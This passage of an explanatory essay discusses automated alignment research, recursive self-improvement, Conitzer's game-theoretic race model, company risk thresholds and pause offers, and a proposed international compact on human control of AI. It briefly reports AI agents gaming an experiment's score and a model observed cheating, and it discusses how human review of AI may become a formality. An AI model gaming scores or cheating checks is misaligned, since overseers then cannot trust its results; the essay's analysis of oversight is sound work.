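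Much of the rest of alignment research is harder to score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving argue against relying too readily on AI to do this research. One reason for caution is that agents gamed even the unusually clear score in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. With a vaguer problem, such as whether a safety argument is convincing, there may be no score to help reveal such gaming.

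Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might hope if they share blind spots. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a reviewer misses a serious flaw one time in five. Three independent reviewers would all miss it with probability

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or less than 1%. Three copies of one model might all miss it for the same reason, and then the figure stays at 20%. Human reviewers share blind spots too, but they aren't copies of the thing they are reviewing.

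In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) calls fully automated alignment research close to a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that does all later alignment work is itself alignment work. It would be the last such work people do, and he doubts they can do it well without knowing what they are preparing for. He points to safety failures of the past two years that, as far as he can tell, nobody had clearly anticipated. He calls such a system a "Hail Mary", though better than nothing if recursive self-improvement is going to start anyway.

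That argument seems right about full automation, but it is weaker against a gradual handover in which people inspect each round and can stop the process, as ReSI's design would allow. Conitzer answers that the inspection may become a formality. Judges who decide on bail already tend to defer to simple software that labels somebody high-risk. He finds it hard to imagine people standing up to a superhuman AI that argues that an even more capable one is safe.

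### Whether to start at all

If checking can't be trusted to keep up, a developer might choose not to start recursive self-improvement. Conitzer analyses this as a game between two players, who could be companies or countries. Starting the process brings a player a benefit of 1. It also does expected damage r to both players, whoever started it. If the damage from two processes adds up, a player's payoffs are:

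| | The other starts | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Don't start | −r | 0 |

Starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. With r = 1/4, both should start, and both end up better off, with 1/2 each. With r = 3/4, each still gains by starting, but they end up with −1/2 each instead of the 0 they would get if neither started. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which people often use to describe the AI race. With r = 3/2, starting is foolish even for a selfish player, because it does that player more harm than good.

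The picture changes if the damage doesn't add up, for example because such processes either always end in disaster or never do. Two are then no worse than one:

| | The other starts | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Don't start | −r | 0 |

When r is again 3/2, a player does best to hold back if the other does (0 against −1/2). If the other player starts, the damage will happen anyway, so it is better to start too and get the benefit (−1/2 against −3/2). It is therefore stable for both to hold back or for both to start. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but each might as well light one if the other is going to.

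He thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two tables. It is easy to fill in the middle. Let a second process add only a fraction k of the first one's damage, so that two together do (1 + k)r. A player whose rival has started will gain by joining in whenever

k × r < 1

With r = 3/2, that holds for any k below two thirds. "They're doing it anyway" remains a good selfish argument for a very dangerous act unless the risks are largely separate.

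This is a deliberately crude model in which both players have the same estimate of r. In reality, they disagree about r most. Suppose one company believes r is 1/4 and another believes it is 3/2. The first will start. If the damage isn't cumulative, the second will then start too, even though it thinks the whole undertaking is a terrible idea. In this version of the game, the most optimistic player's choice therefore determines whether everyone starts.

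No one has a good way to estimate r, either. Conitzer describes a working group at an AI safety event in October 2026 that tried to list conditions for going ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure that the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He attributes this range to people imagining quite different outcomes: a stronger version of today's AI, one that also controls factories and robots, or one whose thinking people can't follow at all.

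### Thresholds, pauses and the Manchester Compact

Companies have so far relied mainly on their own thresholds. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in 2025, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability before releasing it to users. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it plans no release. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's management may accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes tests for a High level of AI self-improvement, so the framework covers AI taking over AI research.

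One of its two weak points is that the company can rewrite it. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and say publicly that it was making the adjustment.

The other is age. In August 2026 OpenAI described its original framework, mostly written in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect methods made for weaker models to fail on stronger ones, but in this case the company noticed that its methods were outdated and replaced them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the current safeguards as layered, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal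 use, and further protections at release.

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that everyone could verify. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. An agreement would also need to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Verification is the main difficulty because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. The inspections and trust behind treaties on other technologies took decades to build.

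How much such an offer would help depends on which of Conitzer's games describes the companies' situation. In the flammable house, each player wants to hold back once sure that the other will, so reliable verification would be nearly enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a company would gain by continuing even if it knew its rival had stopped, so it would also need to face some penalty for continuing.

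OpenAI's two-week pause gave it time to harden its systems, and it still released GPT-6 Astra in September, so short pauses may set companies back less than they fear. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company alone would only change which company leads, which is probably true of a long pause. OpenAI has said it will support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that means less capable systems.

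On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI, and warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September.

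Few people would object to human control as a principle, but it is easy to satisfy on paper. The compact would have an effect only if it specified which decisions people must make and what they must understand when they make them. Its parts on incidents and independent checks look more promising for now. Under them, outside testers could observe a model cheating without settling who designed it, and the police in Philadelphia would not have had to wait two months.
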